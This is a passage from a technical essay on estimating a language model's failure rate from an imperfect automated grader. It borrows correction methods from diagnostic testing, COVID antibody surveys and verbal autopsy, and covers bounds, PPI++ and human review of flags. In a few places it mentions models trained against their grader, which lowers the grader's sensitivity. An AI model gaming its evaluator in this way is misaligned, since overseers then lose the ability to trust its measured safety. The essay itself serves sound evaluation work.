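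Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, repeated the analysis with 6,909 studies from 552 meta-analyses. This time sensitivity also changed consistently with prevalence. The odds of detecting a true case were 1.47 times as high in the quarter of studies with the highest prevalence as in the quarter with the lowest, and the odds of clearing a healthy person were 0.47 times as high. If the example grader's error rates came from the highest quarter and the new model belonged in the lowest, sensitivity would fall from 0.90 to 0.86 and specificity would rise from 0.98 to 0.99. Correcting with the old values would then turn a true failure rate of 1% into −0.2%.

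Prevalence alone doesn't change a test's sensitivity or specificity, so something else must vary with it. Murad and colleagues suggest disease severity, although errors in the reference diagnosis could also explain why the rates vary with prevalence. They advise doctors that a test's published accuracy may not apply to their patients if prevalence is very different from that in the published study.

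Many researchers still ignore the problem. Only 14 of the 92 systematic reviews in Murad and colleagues' data discussed the spectrum effect as a possible influence on accuracy. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, a tutorial, advises readers to consider sensitivity and specificity "inherently stable" and to leave their variation as an advanced topic.

### Antibody surveys during the COVID-19 pandemic

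The spectrum effect could bias surveys of coronavirus antibodies because a random sample of the public includes mild and symptomless infections that hospitals rarely see. Suppose a test detects 95% of past infections in hospital patients but only 75% of mild ones, which leave fewer antibodies. If the test's specificity is 99.5% and 5% of a town's people had mild infections, correcting the survey result with the hospital sensitivity would give an infection rate of 3.9%. The estimate would be about a fifth too low whatever the true rate.

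Specificity was the main problem for the best-known of these surveys. In early April 2020, Bendavid and colleagues tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, and 50 of them (1.5%) tested positive. After weighting the sample to resemble the county's population, they estimated that between 2.5% and 4.2% of residents had been infected, or 50 to 85 times the number of reported cases. These estimates implied that the virus killed 0.12% to 0.2% of the people it infected, far below the 0.5% to 1% that other researchers had estimated.

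The validation data included 401 samples from people known not to have had the virus, of which two tested positive, for a specificity of 0.995. The table shows how much the estimate depends on that figure, using a sensitivity of 0.80 and leaving out the weighting.

| Specificity | False positives expected if nobody was infected | Corrected infection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.000 | 0 | 1.9% |
| 0.995 | 17 | 1.3% |
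| 0.990 | 33 | 0.6% |
| 0.985 | 50 | 0.0% |

At a specificity of 0.985, false positives would account for all 50 positive results. The validation data can't rule this out, because a test with that specificity would produce two or fewer false positives in 401 samples about 6% of the time.

Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, reanalysed the unweighted count, allowing for uncertainty in both error rates, and got a 95% interval for the infection rate of 0% to 1.8%. The original researchers had weighted the count, raising the 50 positives to the equivalent of 94, before they corrected for test errors. *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) points out that this order can understate the uncertainty. Its interval, based on the count of 94, ran from 0.09% to 3.51%.

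### Letting error rates vary between studies

Bendavid and colleagues then revised their report, using 13 studies of the test's specificity and three of its sensitivity. Together, the 13 studies had 16 false positives in 3,324 samples, which again gives a specificity of 0.995. The researchers treated the 13 studies as one large study, and their new interval for the infection rate was 0.7% to 1.8%.

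*Sensitivity and specificity in coronavirus testing* (Gelman and Vehtari, 2022) lists the individual counts, which are much less reassuring. Seven of the studies found no false positives in 2,412 samples, while four small ones found 11 in 341, or 3.2%. At that rate, the survey would have found 107 positives in a county with no infections, more than twice as many as it actually found. Picking out the four worst studies exaggerates the risk, but Gelman and Carpenter cite an analysis by Fithian showing that the counts aren't compatible with a single specificity. Sensitivity also varied between studies, with the test detecting 78 of 85, 27 of 37 and 25 of 35 known infections.

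Gelman and Carpenter therefore built a hierarchical model, in which each study has its own error rates but all the studies' rates come from a common distribution. For specificity in study j, the model is

log[Sp_j / (1 − Sp_j)] ~ Normal(μ, σ)

where μ sets the typical specificity and σ sets how much it varies between studies. Sensitivity has a μ and σ of its own. If σ is zero, every study has the same rate and pooling is correct. As σ grows, the earlier studies reveal less and less about the next one. The Santa Clara survey enters the model as a study with no validation samples of its own, which is also the position of a new model with grader verdicts but no human labels.

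With weak assumptions about σ, the variation in error rates between studies, the interval for the infection rate ran from 0% to 16%. Only 1.5% of people tested positive, but the infection rate could still be 16% if the test detected fewer than one infection in ten, and three sensitivity studies were too few for the model to exclude that. Gelman and Carpenter considered such a low sensitivity unrealistic, so they assumed that error rates vary only modestly between studies. The interval then narrowed to between 0.1% and 2.1%, mostly because of their judgement about the test rather than the data.

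They concluded that the survey was compatible with its published claims and with an infection rate close to zero, although nobody thought the true rate was zero. *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020) used a different method and couldn't reject a rate of zero either.

Lewis and Torgerson advise caution with manufacturers' accuracy figures, because a test can be reliable on laboratory samples and still perform badly in a particular population. Siems and Münnich (2026), in *From case counts to probability sampling*, later simulated a year of random-sample surveys in a German region and applied the Rogan–Gladen estimator to the results. With the right sensitivity and specificity, 95% intervals contained the true infection rate 90% to 93% of the time on average. They did so far less often in another scenario, where the true sensitivity and specificity were 0.80 and 0.90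 but the correction used 0.981 and 0.987. With those figures, a true infection rate of 5% would be estimated at 12.6%.

### Classifying causes of death from interviews

Public health researchers face a similar problem with verbal autopsy, a method used in countries where few deaths lead to a post-mortem. An interviewer asks relatives about the dead person's symptoms, and an algorithm assigns a cause of death from the answers. To find the share of deaths from each cause, researchers correct the algorithm's counts with a confusion matrix, as in the correction for graders with three or more verdicts. They estimate the matrix from a small number of deaths for which doctors also examined tissue samples.

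Researchers at first pooled these deaths across countries to get enough data. Pramanik, Zeger and colleagues (2023) found in *Modeling Structure and Country-specific Heterogeneity in Misclassification Matrices* that the error rates differed substantially between countries, which pooling would hide. But they had only 570 newborn deaths from six countries, grouped into five categories of cause. A separate matrix for each country would have averaged fewer than four deaths per cell, too few for reliable estimates.

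Their solution has two parts. The first reduces the number of error rates to estimate. The algorithm is assumed to recognise cause i outright with probability a_i. When it doesn't, it picks cause j with probability α_j, whatever the true cause was:

P(algorithm picks j | true cause i) = (1 − a_i)·α_j, for j different from i

P(algorithm picks i | true cause i) = a_i + (1 − a_i)·α_i

For five causes, this takes nine numbers instead of 20. The α values also show which causes the algorithm favours. InSilicoVA, the algorithm in this study, picked premature birth too often.

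The second part is a hierarchical model that pulls each country's rates towards the pooled ones, more strongly when the country has few labelled deaths. For sensitivity, the pooled rate had an estimated weight of roughly 25 labelled deaths. If the pooled sensitivity for infections were 0.60 but the algorithm recognised only two of eight in one country, the model would estimate that country's sensitivity at about 0.51. If the algorithm recognised 20 of 80, the estimate would be 0.33, much closer to the observed 0.25.

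The hierarchical model came closer than pooling to the observed error rates for 73% of the combinations of true and assigned cause, but that comparison used the same deaths to fit and to judge the model. Pramanik and colleagues also left out one country at a time and predicted its error rates from the other five. The hierarchical model's point predictions were then about the same as the pooled ones. Its intervals were wider, and scored better for 55% of the combinations. So without labels from a country, the model can't predict in which direction that country's error rates differ from the pooled rates, though its intervals give a more realistic idea of how large the difference might be.

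The current software, which Pramanik, Wilson and colleagues (2026) describe in *VA-Calibration*, supplies separate matrices for seven countries and one combined matrix for all others. It leaves the count for a cause uncorrected when the algorithm assigns that cause about equally often whatever the true cause, which is equivalent to a J near zero. Its developers acknowledge that nobody can directly verify whether the error rates apply to deaths that have no reference diagnosis, but they defend the assumption by arguing that a given disease causes similar symptoms everywhere.

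### Where the comparison with graders breaks down

That defence is weaker for language models. Malaria has the same biology in Mozambique as in Kenya, but nothing comparable keeps one model's wrong answers similar to the next model's. A new training method can eliminate one kind of failure or introduce another. Developers may also train a model against its grader, which has no close equivalent in medicine.

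A hierarchical model of graders would have to assume that the new model comes from the same distribution as the old ones. This may be reasonable for a minor update, but it is doubtful for a model with a new architecture or training method. Few evaluators have labels from many earlier models, and a few models are not enough to estimate well how much a grader's error rates vary between them. The Santa Clara data had the same problem with sensitivity, which only three studies measured. Evaluators can at least keep each model's labels separate, since the pooled specificity of 0.995 hid the differences between the 13 studies.

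Evaluators can get reference labels much more easily than epidemiologists can. A reference diagnosis for verbal autopsy requires a recent death, a family's consent, tissue samples and a panel of experts. The Santa Clara researchers couldn't easily find out which of their 50 positive results were false. An evaluator can run the new model on as many prompts as necessary, pick outputs at random and have people label them within days.

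## What can be reported when the new error rates are unknown?

Nobody knows the grader's sensitivity and specificity on the new model's outputs until people have labelled some of them. In the meantime, an evaluator can report a range instead of a single corrected rate. The range contains every failure rate that fits the observed flag rate and stated limits on sensitivity and specificity. Economists call this approach partial identification. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) applies it to language models used as raters and cites a 1995 paper by Horowitz and Manski as one of its classical sources.

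### From limits on the grader to limits on the failure rate

Suppose the evaluator assumes that, on the new model's outputs, Se is between 0.60 and 0.95 and Sp is between 0.97 and 0.99. The corrected failure rate is highest at the lowest Se and the highest Sp, because the grader then misses many failures and raises few false alarms. It is lowest at the highest Se and the lowest Sp.

The slopes behind the variance formula prove this. The corrected rate has a slope of −φ̂ / J in Se and (1 − φ̂) / J in Sp. If J is positive throughout the stated ranges and φ̂ is between 0 and 1, the slope in Se is never positive and the slope in Sp is never negative. Raising Se can therefore only lower the corrected rate, and raising Sp can only increase it, so the extremes are at opposite corners:

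highest φ̂ = (p + Sp_max − 1) / (Se_min + Sp_max − 1)

lowest φ̂ = (p + Sp_min − 1) / (Se_max + Sp_min − 1)

The argument still holds when the correction gives impossible values. The corrected rate is negative whenever Sp is below 1 − p, whatever Se is, and the evaluator reports any negative value as zero. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (Obradović, 2022) gives the same two formulas for medical tests.

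In the running example, the grader flags 2.88% of the new model's outputs. The highest corrected failure rate is 0.0188 / 0.59, or 3.2%. The lowest is −0.0012 / 0.92, which is slightly negative, so the range runs from 0 to 3.2%. Allowing for sampling error in the flag rate raises the top to about 3.7%. This range is wide for a true rate of 1%, but even at the top of it, the new model looks better than the old one, which failed 4% of the time.

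The table shows how the top of the range depends on the two limits that matter for it.

| Lowest plausible Se | Sp at most 0.98 | Sp at most 0.985 | Sp at most 0.99 | No limit on Sp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| 0.75 | 1.2% | 1.9% | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| 0.60 | 1.5% | 2.4% | 3.2% | 4.8% |
| 0.45 | 2.0% | 3.2% | 4.3% | 6.4% |

The last column is the flag rate divided by the lowest plausible Se. It is always an upper bound, because the correct flags can't outnumber all the flags:

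φ·Se ≤ p, so φ ≤ p / Se ≤ p / Se_min

If Se is at least 0.60, the failure rate is at most 0.0288 / 0.60 = 4.8%, whatever the specificity. This bound counts every false flag as a real failure, so it works well only for a grader that rarely raises false alarms. Here, most of the grader's flags are wrong.

Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, used the same division early in the COVID-19 pandemic. He assumed that the test's specificity was 1 and its sensitivity was between 0.70 and 0.95. If 10% of people tested positive, between 10.5% and 14.3% of those tested were infected. Sensitivity can vary between groups and over time, as long as it stays within these limits.

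Stoye also explains why the limits should be on sensitivity rather than on how often a negative result is correct. An earlier analysis by Manski and Molinari had assumed that 60% to 90% of negative results were correct. This meant that at least 10% of the people who tested negative were infected, so the estimate could never reach zero, even if every test came back negative. With 10% of tests positive, the assumption implied an infection rate of 19% to 46% among those tested and a sensitivity of 0.22 to 0.53, which Stoye considered far too low to be plausible. An evaluator would make the same mistake by assuming that between 0.5% and 2% of unflagged outputs fail. In the running example, that assumption alone puts at least 49 failures among the 9,712 outputs the grader passed.

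The flag rate can also rule out the bottom of the assumed range for Sp. The flag rate can't be lower than 1 − Sp, so a rate of 2.88% means that Sp is at least about 0.971.

The range also shrinks if sensitivity and specificity are known to rise and fall together. For example, they might move along a straight line from a sensitivity of 0.60 and specificity of 0.97 to a sensitivity of 0.95 and specificity of 0.99. This rules out a sensitivity of 0.60 with a specificity of 0.99, the combination that gives the highest failure rate, so the top of the range falls from 3.2% to 2.0%. An evaluator would need evidence that the two rise and fall together, but the best evidence suggests the opposite. In Li's study of coding agents, graders had lower sensitivity and higher specificity on the stronger agents.

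### How far would the error rates have to move?

Some evaluators will find it hard to defend any particular range. They can turn the question round and ask how much the grader would have to change before the conclusion failed. Suppose a company won't release a model that fails more than 2% of the time. The corrected rate with the old Se and Sp is 1.0%, which is acceptable. Setting φ to the limit L in the flag-rate equation and solving for each error rate in turn gives the breakdown points:

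Se* = [p − (1 − L)(1 − Sp)] / L

Sp* = 1 − (p − L·Se) / (1 − L)

For a 2% limit, Se* is (0.0288 − 0.0196) / 0.02 = 0.46, and Sp* is 1 − 0.0108 / 0.98 = 0.989. The model's failure rate would reach the limit if sensitivity had fallen from 0.90 to 0.46, or if specificity had risen from 0.98 to 0.989, with the other unchanged.

| Limit on the failure rate | Sensitivity would have to fall to | Or specificity would have to rise to |
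|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 0.61 | 0.984 |
| 2% | 0.46 | 0.989 |
| 3% | 0.31 | 0.998 |
| 4% | 0.24 | No value is high enough |

A fall in sensitivity to 0.46 is large but plausible, since sensitivity fell to 0.47 in the earlier example of training against the grader. The rise in specificity to 0.989 is smaller but more worrying. It means the grader wrongly flags 1.1% of acceptable outputs instead of 2%, which could happen if the new model simply wrote more plainly. The old labels barely rule out a specificity of 0.989 even for the old model. If that were the true value, a calibration set with 500 labelled passes would still contain ten or more false flags about one time in twenty.

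Smaller changes can also add up. If sensitivity fell to 0.70 and specificity rose to 0.985, the failure rate would be just over 2%, although neither change alone would raise it that far. A report should give some of these combinations as well as the two separate breakdown points.

### Testing against a safety limit

The *Noisy but Valid* test by Feng and colleagues deals with the same kind of limit but adds sampling error. It starts from the assumption that the model's failure rate is at or above the limit L, and certifies the model only if the grader's verdicts make that assumption hard to maintain. First, it converts the limit on failures into a limit on flags:

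L′ = (1 − Sp) + J·L

A model that fails exactly 2% of the time should have a flag rate of 0.02 + 0.88 × 0.02, or 3.76%. Next, the test lowers this limit to allow for chance. For a 5% risk of certifying a model that is at the limit, the new model's flag rate must be below

c = L′ − 1.645·√[ L′(1 − L′)/n + L²·Se(1 − Se)/m_F + (1 − L)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/m_P ]

The three terms cover the graded outputs, the labelled failures and the labelled passes. With 10,000 graded outputs, 200 labelled failures and 500 labelled passes, c is 2.70%. The new model's flag rate is 2.88%, so the test doesn't certify it, even though the model fails only 1% of the time and the grader's error rates haven't changed. If the evaluator knew Se and Sp exactly, c would be 3.45% and the test would certify the model. Feng and colleagues call this difference between knowing the grader's error rates and estimating them the "Oracle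 Gap". About 760 labelled passes would raise c to the new model's flag rate.

Feng and colleagues prove that the risk of wrongly certifying a model is at most the chosen 5%, plus terms that shrink as the samples grow. They warn that the approximation may be poor when failures are rare or the calibration set is very small. In one of their own examples, the test wrongly certified a small language model that got 41% of its answers wrong when sorting offensive tweets, against a limit of 30%. Among 25 labelled tweets, the grader had wrongly flagged nine of the 17 that the model got right, a false-flag rate of 53%, which put L′ at 67%. The grader flagged 44.7% of the full set, which was below L′.

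The flag rate in this example was lower than the estimated false-flag rate, so the Rogan–Gladen estimate would have been about −17%. An evaluator who checked for impossible values before running the test would have had a reason not to run it.

The theorem also assumes that the labelled and graded outputs are independent samples from the same source. Feng and colleagues say that their method certifies a model relative to its calibration data. If those data came from an older model, the 5% risk no longer applies. A rise in specificity is again the main danger, because it lowers the new model's flag rate without improving its outputs.

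The test can allow for a stated change. If sensitivity may have fallen by up to a, and specificity may have risen by up to b, the lowest flag rate that a model at the limit could have is

L″ = L′ − L·a − (1 − L)·b

and the evaluator uses L″ in place of L′. Suppose a is 0.10 and b is 0.005. The fall in sensitivity takes 0.2 points off the limit and the rise in specificity takes off 0.49, which leaves 3.07%. Subtracting the allowance for chance gives a threshold of 2.02%. At the old specificity, a model that never failed would have a flag rate of 2%, so almost no model could pass reliably. An evaluator who finds this out before grading anything has learned that the old labels can't certify a 2% limit with this grader, unless there are grounds for a smaller b.

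Feng and colleagues use prior limits for a different purpose. When a rate is known to lie in an interval, they move any estimate outside it to the nearest end, which makes the test less erratic when there are few labels. In the tweet example, capping the estimated false-flag rate at 20% would have reduced L′ to 44%, and the test would have correctly withheld the certificate. But this method replaces one estimate with another and doesn't protect against every value in the interval. Feng and colleagues also warn that the test may become invalid if the true rate is outside the interval.

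### Correcting within groups

Sometimes the evaluator can see part of what has changed. The new model may write longer answers, or users may ask it about different topics. The evaluator can then follow Lee and colleagues' suggestion and correct each group g separately:

φ̂ = Σ w_g · (p_g + Sp_g − 1) / (Se_g + Sp_g − 1)

Here w_g is the share of the new model's outputs in group g and p_g is the flag rate in that group, both of which the evaluator can observe. Se_g and Sp_g come from the old labels in the same group. This method assumes only that the grader's error rates stay the same within each group, so the mix of groups can change. Shen and colleagues offer a version of their estimator that works this way, for graders that are better on some kinds of output than on others.

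The choice of groups decides whether it works. Take the earlier grader that wrongly flags 1% of plain answers and 6% of long, hedged or unusually formatted ones. The share of the second kind rises from a fifth to a half, and the ordinary correction gives 2.7% instead of 1%. Grouping by style fixes this:

| Style of new answers | Share | Flag rate | Old Sp in group | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
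| Plain | 50% | 1.89% | 0.99 | 1.0% |
| Hedged or unusual | 50% | 6.84% | 0.94 | 1.0% |

If the evaluator groups by topic instead, and the new model hedges equally often on every topic, specificity falls from 0.98 to 0.965 in each group and the corrected failure rate is still 2.7%. The grouped correction looks more careful than the ordinary one but has the same error. The evaluator could not detect this error from the verdicts, because they chose the groups by guessing what had changed.

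Splitting the outputs into groups also leaves fewer labels for each group. Only about 100 of the 500 old labelled passes would be hedged answers, but hedged answers make up half of the new outputs. The margin of error on the correct estimate of 1.0% would be about 2.8 points, twice the margin of the original correction.

A new model may also produce outputs with no counterpart in the old labels, such as answers in a language the old model never used. Ameur and colleagues advise correcting only where the calibration data cover the target and the grader is informative, and reporting a set of possible values otherwise. If 5% of the outputs are of a new kind and the other 95% have a corrected rate of 1.0%, the overall rate is between 0.95% and 5.95%. If the grader flags 3% of the new group and we assume it catches at least 60% of the failures there, the group's failure rate is at most 5%, and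 the overall rate is at most 1.2%.

Failure type needs different treatment, because nobody can sort unlabelled outputs by how they fail. But overall sensitivity must lie between the lowest and highest sensitivity for any type. For the earlier grader, which catches 98% of blunt failures and 50% of subtle ones, overall sensitivity is between 0.50 and 0.98, whatever the mix. That grader flagged 2.6% of the new model's outputs. If specificity is still 0.98, the corrected failure rate is between 0.6% and 1.25%, a range that contains the true 1%. This works as long as the new model produces no new type of failure that the grader catches less than half the time.

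### Choosing plausible ranges

The breakdown by failure type can justify a range because it gives a reason to expect sensitivity to stay within the limits. Knowledge of how a test works can also justify one. Obradović cites researchers who took the specificity of laboratory coronavirus tests to be perfect because the tests didn't react to other viruses. Similarly, if a grader is a program that compares final answers, that can justify a high minimum for its sensitivity.

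Errors in the human labels should widen the range even if the model hasn't changed. Obradović's main example is a rapid coronavirus test that missed 15.4% of the infections found by a laboratory test. If the laboratory test misses 10% of infections, the rapid test's true miss rate is between 20% and 23.9%. By the same reasoning, if reviewers overlooked a tenth of the old model's failures but never marked an acceptable output as a failure, a grader with a measured sensitivity of 0.90 could have a true sensitivity as low as 0.81. That would happen if the grader passed every failure the reviewers overlooked.

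Agreement between several graders is a poor substitute for labels. Some statistical methods estimate each rater's error rates without correct labels, but they usually assume that the raters err independently. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* notes that without independence, those methods no longer give a single answer. The paper relies on external, human-checked calibration to set the limits.

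The most obvious way to limit how far the error rates could have moved is to use the grader's record on past models. An evaluator with labels from several updates could take the largest fall in sensitivity and the largest rise in specificity seen so far, and use them as limits on the new changes. Suppose there have been four updates and the fifth is of the same kind. The new fall in sensitivity is equally likely to rank anywhere among the five, so it has a one in five chance of being the largest and exceeding its limit. The same is true of the rise in specificity, so the chance that at least one limit is too narrow is between 20% and 40%. Reducing the risk for each limit to 5% would take 19 past updates, and few evaluators have labels from that many.

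Even this calculation is optimistic, because the next update may not resemble the earlier ones. Fiedler's results show that a short record can mislead, although they compare two models on several subjects rather than successive updates. In mathematics, law and engineering, Mistral Large's specificity differed between the two models by at most 6 points and its sensitivity by at most 16. An evaluator who had seen only those subjects might have allowed for changes of that size in either direction. In biology, where specificity fell much further, those allowances would have put Gemma 3's failure rate between about 47% and 100%, but the true rate was 23.4%.

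A hierarchical model of past updates has the same weakness. Published figures also need care. Stoye took his range for sensitivity from the medical literature, but still reminded users that the test might detect fewer infections in people without symptoms. An evaluator can at least choose the ranges before seeing the new model's flag rate, because afterwards it is too easy to settle on a minimum sensitivity that keeps the model under its limit.

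## What do fresh labels from the new model buy?

If people label some of the new model's outputs, an evaluator can estimate how far the grader's error rates have moved. But the same labels measure the failure rate directly, so the grader may no longer add anything. How much it adds depends on the failure rate, the correction formula and which outputs people label.

### Combining new labels with the grader's verdicts

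Suppose people label m of the new model's outputs, chosen at random, and the grader alone marks the other n. The most familiar option, model-specific calibration, estimates Se and Sp from the m labels and puts them into the Rogan–Gladen estimator. It assumes nothing about the old model.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) doesn't estimate Se and Sp at all. It measures the grader's net error on the labelled outputs and subtracts that from the flag rate on the rest. If ȳ is the share of labelled outputs that fail and p_lab is the share of them that the grader flags,

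φ̂ = p − (p_lab − ȳ)

With a poor grader, this can be less precise than ignoring the verdicts. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fixed the problem by adding a weight, λ:

φ̂ = ȳ + λ·(p − p_lab)

A λ of 1 gives PPI and a λ of 0 gives the human labels alone. The weight that minimises the variance is

λ = Cov(label, verdict) / [(1 + m/n)·Var(verdict)]

where the covariance is the share of outputs that both fail and get a flag, minus the product of the two separate shares.

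In the running example, people might label 1,000 of the 10,000 outputs and, by chance, find 13 failures instead of the expected ten. The grader flagged 12 of the 13, along with 22 acceptable outputs, so it flagged 3.4% of the sample but only 2.82% of the other 9,000. A sample with more than its share of flags probably has more than its share of failures too, so the estimate should come down from 1.3%. The covariance is 0.012 − 0.013 × 0.034 = 0.0116 and the variance of the verdicts is 0.0288 × 0.9712 = 0.0280, which makes λ 0.37. The estimate is

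1.3% + 0.37 × (2.82% − 3.4%) = 1.1%

PPI and Rogan–Gladen both give about 0.7% with the same labels. The true rate is 1%.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* derives the estimator with the smallest possible large-sample variance. For yes-or-no verdicts it comes down to two shares from the new labels:

φ̂ = (flag rate)·(share of labelled flags that fail) + (1 − flag rate)·(share of labelled passes that fail)

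Here the estimate is 2.88% × 12/34 + 97.12% × 1/966, or 1.1% again. The fraction 12/34 is the grader's precision. Precision measured on the old model would be wrong if the failure rate had changed, but these labels come from the new model. The paper proves that PPI++ with the best λ has the same large-sample variance as this estimator, and that PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the grader is perfect.

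The table gives the 95% margins for 700 randomly chosen labels and 9,300 further verdicts, with Se = 0.90 and Sp = 0.98.

| Estimator | 1% fail | 30% fail |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±0.74 points | ±3.4 points |
| Rogan–Gladen, calibrated on the new labels | ±1.26 points | ±2.0 points |
| PPI | ±1.11 points | ±1.8 points |
| PPI++ or the efficient estimator | ±0.64 points | ±1.7 points |

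Lee and colleagues work out when correcting a grader's verdicts with Rogan–Gladen beats using human labels alone, assuming unlimited verdicts. If Se and Sp are equal, both must be at least 0.85 even in the most favourable case, a failure rate of 50%. At a failure rate of 1%, both must be at least 0.99, and below that it is better to discard the verdicts and use only the human labels. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

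### What happens with a poor grader

For yes-or-no verdicts, the best λ can also be written as

λ = [n / (n + m)] · φ(1 − φ)·J / [p(1 − p)]

J is in the numerator of λ, so as the grader gets worse, λ shrinks towards zero and PPI++ approaches the plain human estimate. Rogan–Gladen divides by J, so its margin grows. At a 1% failure rate, the earlier grader with Se = 0.30 and Sp = 0.80 would give a λ of about 0.006 and a PPI++ margin of ±0.74 points, the same as without a grader. Rogan–Gladen's margin would be about ±31 points.

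The simulations in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* show the same contrast. With Se and Sp both at 0.60, Rogan–Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those from PPI++. The paper also used real Chatbot Arena votes on three pairings of Claude Opus 4 with another model, with a random 10% of the votes as the labelled sample each time. On average, the 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen and 27 to 30 with PPI++. But the labelled samples had only 41 to 49 votes, and by the usual formula that many human labels alone would give intervals about 24 to 26 points wide. With graders this weak (J between 0.14 and 0.46), PPI++ avoided Rogan–Gladen's very wide intervals but gained little precision from the grades.

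Angelopoulos and colleagues prove, for large samples only, that PPI++ is never less precise than human labels alone. When failures are rare, even a sample of several hundred labels can be effectively small. If a model fails 1% of the time, 300 random labels have a 5% chance of including no failures. Then ȳ and λ are both zero, and the formula gives a failure rate of 0% with no apparent uncertainty. PPI++ also needs the labelled outputs to be a random sample of those the grader grades, which rules out labelling whatever is easiest to review.

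### PPI++ with old labels is Rogan–Gladen

PPI++ looks so much better behaved that an evaluator might want to use it with the old model's labels. Fiedler proves that this gains nothing. With the old model's labelled failure rate and flag rate in place of ȳ and p_lab, the estimator is

φ̂_new = φ̂_old + λ·(p_new − p_old)

As in the earlier comparison of two models, only λ = 1/J makes this right on average. The old failure rate, flag rate, Se and Sp all come from one set of labelled outputs, so they satisfy the flag-rate equation exactly:

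p_old = φ̂_old·Se + (1 − φ̂_old)(1 − Sp)

Solving for the old failure rate gives φ̂_old = (p_old + Sp − 1) / J. Substituting this, with λ = 1/J, makes the old flag rate cancel:

φ̂_new = (p_old + Sp − 1)/J + (p_new − p_old)/J = (p_new + Sp − 1)/J

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator. In the running example, 4% + (2.88% − 5.52%)/0.88 = 1%.

The proof also shows that the protection against a poor grader depends on having labels from the new model. With those labels, ȳ is right on average, so λ can be chosen to reduce the variance. If the labels come from the old model, λ has to remove the bias from using the old model's failure rate, and it can't shrink when J is small. An evaluator who kept the variance-minimising λ, which is about 0.65 for the old model, would estimate 2.3% instead of 1%.

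### A limit on how many labels a grader can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, asked how much any method of this type could save. They proved that no unbiased estimator can have a lower variance than PPI++ with the best λ, given random labels and yes-or-no verdicts. Even with unlimited verdicts, the grader multiplies the value of each label by at most

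1 / (1 − ρ²), where ρ² = J²·φ(1 − φ) / [p(1 − p)]

and ρ is the correlation between the human labels and the verdicts.

They then showed that if the grader is right at least half the time but no more often than the model, ρ² is at most one half, so the grader can cut the number of labels needed by at most half. This limit applies in the running example because the grader is wrong on 2.1% of outputs and the model on 1%. There ρ² is 0.27, so each label used with the grader is worth at most 1.38 labels used alone. When 30% of outputs fail, the same grader is right much more often than the model, and each label is worth up to five. False flags are the main obstacle at a 1% failure rate, where each label would be worth about ten if the grader had perfect specificity.

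Dorner and colleagues calculated the factor for several graders on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, and for GPT-4 on MT-Bench, a test of chatbots. It was below two, often well below, except when strong models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B on MMLU. High agreement with human labels doesn't guarantee any saving. They show that a grader can agree with human labels on nearly every output and still have zero correlation with them. This can happen when failures are rare and the grader flags outputs at random.

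Correcting with old error rates can avoid this limit, because the old labels provide information about the grader that would otherwise have to come from new labels. This helps only if the old error rates still hold on the new model. The limit also applies only to random sampling, and an evaluator who already has the grader's verdicts can use them to choose which outputs to label.

### Reviewing every flag

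The most useful outputs to label in the running example are the 288 flagged ones. Reviewers would find that 90 are real failures and 198 are false alarms. False alarms then no longer need correcting, and specificity drops out of the formula:

φ̂ = (confirmed failures / all outputs) / Se

Dividing 0.9% by the old sensitivity of 0.90 gives an estimated failure rate of 1.0%. The margin is about ±0.2 points, compared with ±1.4 for the original correction. Dev and colleagues' assistants needed five minutes per answer, and at that rate the review would take 24 hours.

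The estimate still depends on the old sensitivity. If the grader's sensitivity has changed, the estimate is the true failure rate multiplied by new Se / old Se:

| Grader on the new model | Flags to review | Confirmed | Estimate after review | Rogan–Gladen with old rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rates still hold | 288 | 90 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Specificity falls to 0.97 | 387 | 90 | 1.0% | 2.1% |
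| Specificity rises to 0.99 | 189 | 90 | 1.0% | −0.1% |
| Sensitivity falls to 0.60 | 258 | 60 | 0.67% | 0.66% |

The review removes the errors that matter most when failures are rare, but it doesn't address the last row. It also makes a lower bound on sensitivity more useful. If Se is at least 0.60, the failure rate is at most 0.9% / 0.60 = 1.5%, whereas dividing the unreviewed flag rate by 0.60 gave 4.8%. At least 0.9% of these outputs failed regardless of the sensitivity, because people have seen those failures.

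### Looking for missed failures

The grader missed ten failures among the 9,712 outputs it didn't flag. A random sample of 1,000 of those outputs would contain about one of the missed failures, with a 34% chance of containing none.

If the sample of unflagged outputs contained no failures, the share of failures among all unflagged outputs would be below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence, so the failure rate in this batch would be between 0.9% and 1.2%. Scaling up the failures found in the sample to all unflagged outputs and adding the 90 confirmed ones gives an estimate that uses nothing from the old model. This takes 1,288 labels and has a margin of about ±0.27 points. Without a grader, the same margin would take about 5,300 randomly chosen labels. The grader saves about three quarters of the labels, even though it errs more often than the model, because people use its verdicts to choose which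 outputs to label.

A large fall in sensitivity would show up in the same sample. If sensitivity has fallen to 0.60, reviewers will confirm 60 flagged failures and the grader will have missed another 40. At the old sensitivity, 60 confirmed failures would imply only about seven missed ones. Reviewing about 1,050 unflagged outputs gives an 80% chance of finding at least three failures, compared with less than 4% at the old sensitivity.

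### Adding constraints to a few labels

Shen and colleagues start from the same data as PPI++ but use constrained maximum likelihood. They choose the failure rate, sensitivity and false-flag rate that make the human labels and the grader's verdicts most probable. Without constraints, this method is as precise as PPI++ in large samples. The constraints keep sensitivity and the false-flag rate within 75% credible intervals based on the new labels. If the grader had caught six of seven labelled failures, for example, sensitivity would have to lie between about 0.62 and 0.92. These limits stop the estimate from taking implausible values when labels are scarce, and they widen as the number of labels falls.

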